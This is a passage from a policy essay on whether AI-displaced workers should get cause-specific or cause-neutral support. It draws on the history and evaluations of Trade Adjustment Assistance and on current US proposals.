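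Economists call a promise like this time-inconsistent, because whoever makes it will later have a reason to break it. Workers who foresee this will reject compensation and demand prevention, even though a promise they could rely on would leave both sides better off. American unions came to call federal aid for workers hurt by trade "burial insurance" and focused on resisting imports.

In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Magistro and her co-authors urge governments to adopt good policies before AI layoffs grow, while those policies still have wide support, because several countries responded to layoffs from offshoring with tariffs and deportations that didn't work.

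The best historical test is Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for workers who lose jobs to imports. Jacob Leibenluft, a former White House budget official, tells its history in Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). Most of its expansions came when a president or party needed votes on something else:

| Year | What happened to the programme | What else was going on |
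|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Congress created it | Kennedy wanted lower tariffs |
| 1974 | Looser rules and larger benefits | Congress set up a faster process for approving trade deals |
| 1981 | Congress cut the payments | Reagan wanted to end the programme |
| 2002 | A tax credit for health insurance | Democrats asked for it in return for votes on trade negotiations |
| 2009 | Service workers and wage insurance added | Recession and a surge of Chinese imports |
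| 2022 | The programme lapsed | Congress didn't act |

This mostly fits the argument about broken promises. After Congress passed Kennedy's trade law, the White House did little to make the aid work, and nobody received any for seven years. When support for trade deals collapsed after 2015, few politicians still needed the programme to help pass them, and efforts to reform it stalled.

The 2009 expansion, the largest since the 1970s, is an exception. It came after the damage was done, as part of a law to fight the recession. So politicians can regain the motive if enough people are out of work at once. That is less reassuring for workers whom AI displaces a few at a time in an otherwise healthy economy.

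Workers also have less to bargain with over AI than they had over trade. Kennedy needed Congress's approval to lower tariffs, but Ruth's employer could buy a scheduling system without anyone's vote. Unions can bargain where they have members. In the 1960s some of them negotiated "automation funds" with employers, run jointly by labour, management and outside experts. Those running the fund at the meatpacker Armour learned from early mistakes how to combine retraining with help to relocate. Union contracts are harder to abandon than campaign promises, but they protect only members.

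Another way to bind politicians is to decide the response in advance. Third Way, a centrist American think tank, wants unemployment insurance with automatic triggers, so that support expands without a new vote when layoffs spike. Nobody can say how large the response should be, since the forecasts cited in Anthropic's (2026) economic policy framework range from modest growth to an economy that doubles while wages collapse. A trigger can adjust to either outcome, but Congress can repeal it or never switch it on. The 1974 law created a trust fund for displaced workers that was meant to grow with imports, but the government never put it into operation.

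Those who would pay start to resist as soon as a proposal looks serious. In South Korea, a presidential adviser floated a "citizens' dividend" from AI businesses, funded by excess tax revenue. Confusion over the idea helped push the stock market down 5 per cent before it recovered. Polls of the public don't measure that kind of opposition. Solon and Gramm object on principle, arguing in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that such safety nets have failed before and could leave millions of workers idle.

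Support among ordinary voters can also drop sharply when they would have to pay. In the Politico poll, 37 per cent would support a new data centre in their area, but only 23 per cent would if it added $5 a month to their energy bill. Most polls on help for displaced workers either name AI companies as the payer or don't specify one.

### What happened to aid tied to imports

Trade Adjustment Assistance shows what can go wrong after enactment. Kennedy argued that people injured by foreign competition should not bear the full burden of a policy that benefited the country. Putting this claim about deservingness into law required a rule for identifying those people. Under the 1962 law, workers had to show that imports had risen because of trade agreements, and that this was the major cause of their job loss. Those who did would receive up to 75 per cent of their old wage, including unemployment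 benefit, for a year, and for another 26 weeks if they trained.

Workers filed 26 petitions in about the first six years, and the government approved none. Congress had tightened the wording during negotiations, and the tariff commission that judged the petitions read it even more strictly. Approvals began in November 1969. Under looser rules adopted in 1974, the government certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981.

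Then the approval rate fell from 81 per cent in 1980 to below 15 per cent in 1981 and 1982, because the Reagan administration took a harder line. The causes of the layoffs can't have changed that much in a year. Later research by the economist Benjamin Hyman relies on a similar inconsistency. Some investigators were much more likely than others to approve petitions from the same industry, so the official finding on whether imports had caused a layoff depended partly on who handled the case.

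Most of the people the programme was for received nothing. As many as two million American jobs disappeared because of Chinese competition in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006 the programme covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Six years at that rate would have covered only 780,000 people, or 39 per cent of two million, and fewer than 300,000 of them would have started training. Approval could also take months or years, so help often came long after the layoff.

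Researchers disagree about what the aid did for recipients. Mathematica, a research firm, followed recipients for four years and in 2012 estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant, mainly because people in training weren't earning. Hyman followed workers for ten years and found that they earned about $50,000 more than they would have without the programme, although they gave up roughly $10,000 while training. His estimate is more convincing because he compared workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to strict ones, which comes close to random assignment. His longer follow-up also matters, because the costs of training come before the gains.

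The wage insurance added in 2009 has the strongest results. Hyman and two co-authors compared workers just above and just below the minimum age of 50. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 per cent more likely to be employed in the first two years and earned $18,000 more over four years. The scheme brought the government more revenue than it cost.

Denying workers assistance also had political effects. The political scientist Yotam Margalit found that in 2004, job losses from foreign competition cost the president's party more votes than other job losses, and more so where the government had denied more workers assistance. Other researchers found that counties with more successful petitions later asked for fewer tariffs, and that higher approval of petitions was associated with a slightly lower vote for Donald Trump in 2016. These are correlations between places, and counties where petitions succeed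 may differ in other ways. Still, they suggest that promising help and then refusing it may leave people angrier than never promising it.

### Deciding whether AI took the job

A law that gave special help to workers displaced by AI would need a test of whether AI caused a job loss, which is harder to establish than it was for imports. A firm with nine schedulers might lose a third of its deliveries in the same year that it buys an AI system with which two people can do the work of three. It would then need only four schedulers, so five would lose their jobs.

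The firm goes from nine workers to four because lost business and AI each reduce the staff it needs by a third. Whichever cause is counted first accounts for three of the five lost jobs, and the other accounts for two. Under a rule that AI must be the major cause, an official could defend counting either one first, and neither order identifies which of the five people AI displaced.

Ruth's case would be easy, because her employer bought the system and cut seven jobs at once. Many other cases would be harder. A copywriter may lose her job because her agency's clients now write their own advertisements with a chatbot, even though the agency has never used AI. If a 23-year-old was never hired, there is no layoff to investigate.

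Officials would make mistakes in both directions. Suppose 1,000 people lose their jobs and AI is the cause for 200 of them, about the share American employers have reported for 2026. If officials judge each case correctly 80 per cent of the time, they approve 160 of those 200 and also 160 of the other 800. Half the aid goes to people AI didn't displace, while 40 people it did displace get nothing. Critics will call the misdirected aid waste, and if officials respond by demanding more proof, they will refuse more of the people the law is meant to help. Leibenluft thinks fear of helping the wrong workers crippled the trade programme in this way.

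Evidence about why jobs were cut would become less reliable once money depended on it. Employers know the reason best, but if the law taxed firms that replaced people with AI, they would stop giving AI as the reason. If the law instead paid displaced workers at no cost to the firm, employers would have good reason to name AI, since doing so would help their former staff and might make the layoffs look more excusable. Either rule would make Challenger's monthly count of AI layoffs unreliable.

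### Who qualifies and who pays

Cause-neutral aid avoids the test by helping everyone who loses a job through no fault of their own. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* proposes a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* also recommends ordinary support over special schemes. The idea dates back to at least 1973, when President Nixon proposed phasing out Trade Adjustment Assistance in return for better unemployment benefits for all.

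The public's judgments support treating displaced workers alike, whatever the cause, more than the debate about AI would suggest. A law that paid a worker displaced by AI more than one who lost the same job because of an employer's bad lease would draw a distinction that most people in the experiments didn't seem to make. It could also look unfair when judged by need. Leibenluft objects to giving a well-paid worker displaced by AI much more than a low-paid worker laid off for some other reason.

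One reply from supporters of AI-specific aid is that AI will do unusual damage. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* proposes "AI Displacement Insurance", which would provide income and retraining, because automation could reinforce itself as firms copy one another and demand for human work shrinks. A worker whose whole occupation is disappearing may also need longer support than one whose firm failed in a healthy industry. Leibenluft accepts that displaced workers can face special harms, as those displaced by trade did, and would add targeted help on top of a higher floor of support for everyone.

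Another reply is that cause-neutral aid costs more. If AI causes a fifth of layoffs, cause-neutral aid covers five times as many people as AI-specific aid, so the same budget gives each person a fifth as much. An AI-specific programme would be cheap at present. Employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, and paying each worker $10,000 would cost about $1.4 billion.

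The third reply concerns funding. Many Americans want AI companies to pay, but that doesn't require a programme only for workers displaced by AI. Congress could tax AI companies as a group and use the revenue for everyone who loses work, without deciding why each worker lost a job. The tax would rest on the judgment that those who gain from AI should contribute, and the benefit on the judgment that people who lose a job through no fault of their own deserve help. Most voters in the Data for Progress poll supported a tax of this kind to fund unemployment insurance, though the question left out that some of the money would go to workers displaced by something else. Nobody seems to have tested whether including that information would lower support.

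An intermediate option is to presume eligibility by occupation. Leibenluft suggests that workers in high-risk occupations could qualify automatically when they lose their jobs, and could get help before a layoff if they want to change careers. Ruth would qualify as a scheduler without having to prove why she lost her job. A scheduler whose firm lost its biggest customer would also qualify, which would cost some money but avoid an investigation. However, the list would need constant updating, and workers in every occupation would have a reason to lobby for a place on it. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends collecting frequent data on AI use and job changes, which such a list would require. It also suggests exploring a scalable "automation adjustment assistance" programme.

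### Proposals in late 2026

Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, has been working on a bill that would add income support to unemployment benefits for workers who are retraining after being displaced by AI, according to The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn't Ready for Artificial Intelligence*. The two conditions match how people judge deservingness, since the worker wasn't at fault and is making an effort. Similar conditions caused the most trouble for Trade Adjustment Assistance. Officials would have to decide whether AI caused the job loss, and many recipients of trade aid didn't train even when payments depended on it, because they couldn't find a good course or didn't think one was worthwhile.

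Leibenluft cites the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which senators introduced on 3 December 2025, as one of several documents that treat Trade Adjustment Assistance as a model. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Other ideas are further from becoming law. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, calls for a mass employment programme funded by AI. If anyone without work could join, there would be no need to check why they were out of work.

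In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, the economist Robert Litan proposes what he calls transition insurance and estimates its cost. He has worked on the problem for two decades. In 2005 he helped design a wage insurance scheme, described in Brainard, Litan and Warren's *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring*. It would have paid permanently displaced full-time workers half the gap between their old and new earnings, up to $10,000 a year for two years. The estimated cost was $3.5 billion a year, or $25 per worker.

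The title of the 2005 plan mentions offshoring, but the rule covers anyone whose job is permanently gone. The vivid threat of offshoring could therefore help justify the scheme without each worker having to prove it was the cause. The cap also settles part of the dispute over need. Ruth would still get her $8,000, but the developer whose salary fell by $50,000 would get $10,000 instead of $25,000. People who find no job would get nothing, and there will be more people in that position if AI reduces the number of jobs.

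Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (November 2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace of AI job losses does not justify failing to pass policies that would help workers now. The same uncertainty is a reason to prefer help that does not depend on why a worker lost their job. A better unemployment system would be useful even if AI displaced few people, while a fund reserved for workers displaced by AI might go unused or run out.

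### Claiming the help

Even if Ruth meets every rule, she gets nothing unless she applies. In 2022 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that almost 75 per cent of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied for unemployment benefits. Equitable Growth cites research that attributes this to confusion about the rules and a complicated application. Some may not have needed the benefits because they expected to find work within days.

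Conditions meant to keep out the undeserving add to the confusion. Ruth turned down her employer's training course, which may not disqualify her, but a form asking whether she did anything to cause her job loss could make her think it does. A neighbour who supports the question because it excludes people dismissed for misconduct does not want to discourage Ruth. The same thing happened on a larger scale in the 1980s, when applications for trade aid fell sharply after the cuts. One expert thought many workers believed the programme no longer existed.

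People are more likely to claim benefits if someone they trust tells them how. Unions filed many of the petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance and helped members use it. Hertel-Fernandez proposes union-run funds, which would give unions a formal role. But he points out that union membership is at a historic low, so most displaced office workers would be dealing with a union for the first time.

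The government could also contact workers itself. American employers must already give 60 days' notice of many mass layoffs. If that notice started each worker's claim automatically, Ruth would get help unless she declined it, instead of having to apply. She would also get it sooner, which matters because long spells without work lower people's earnings and damage their health even after they find another job. Layoffs too small to require notice would need another way to start claims, and a firm that lays off its schedulers one or two at a time could stay below the threshold.
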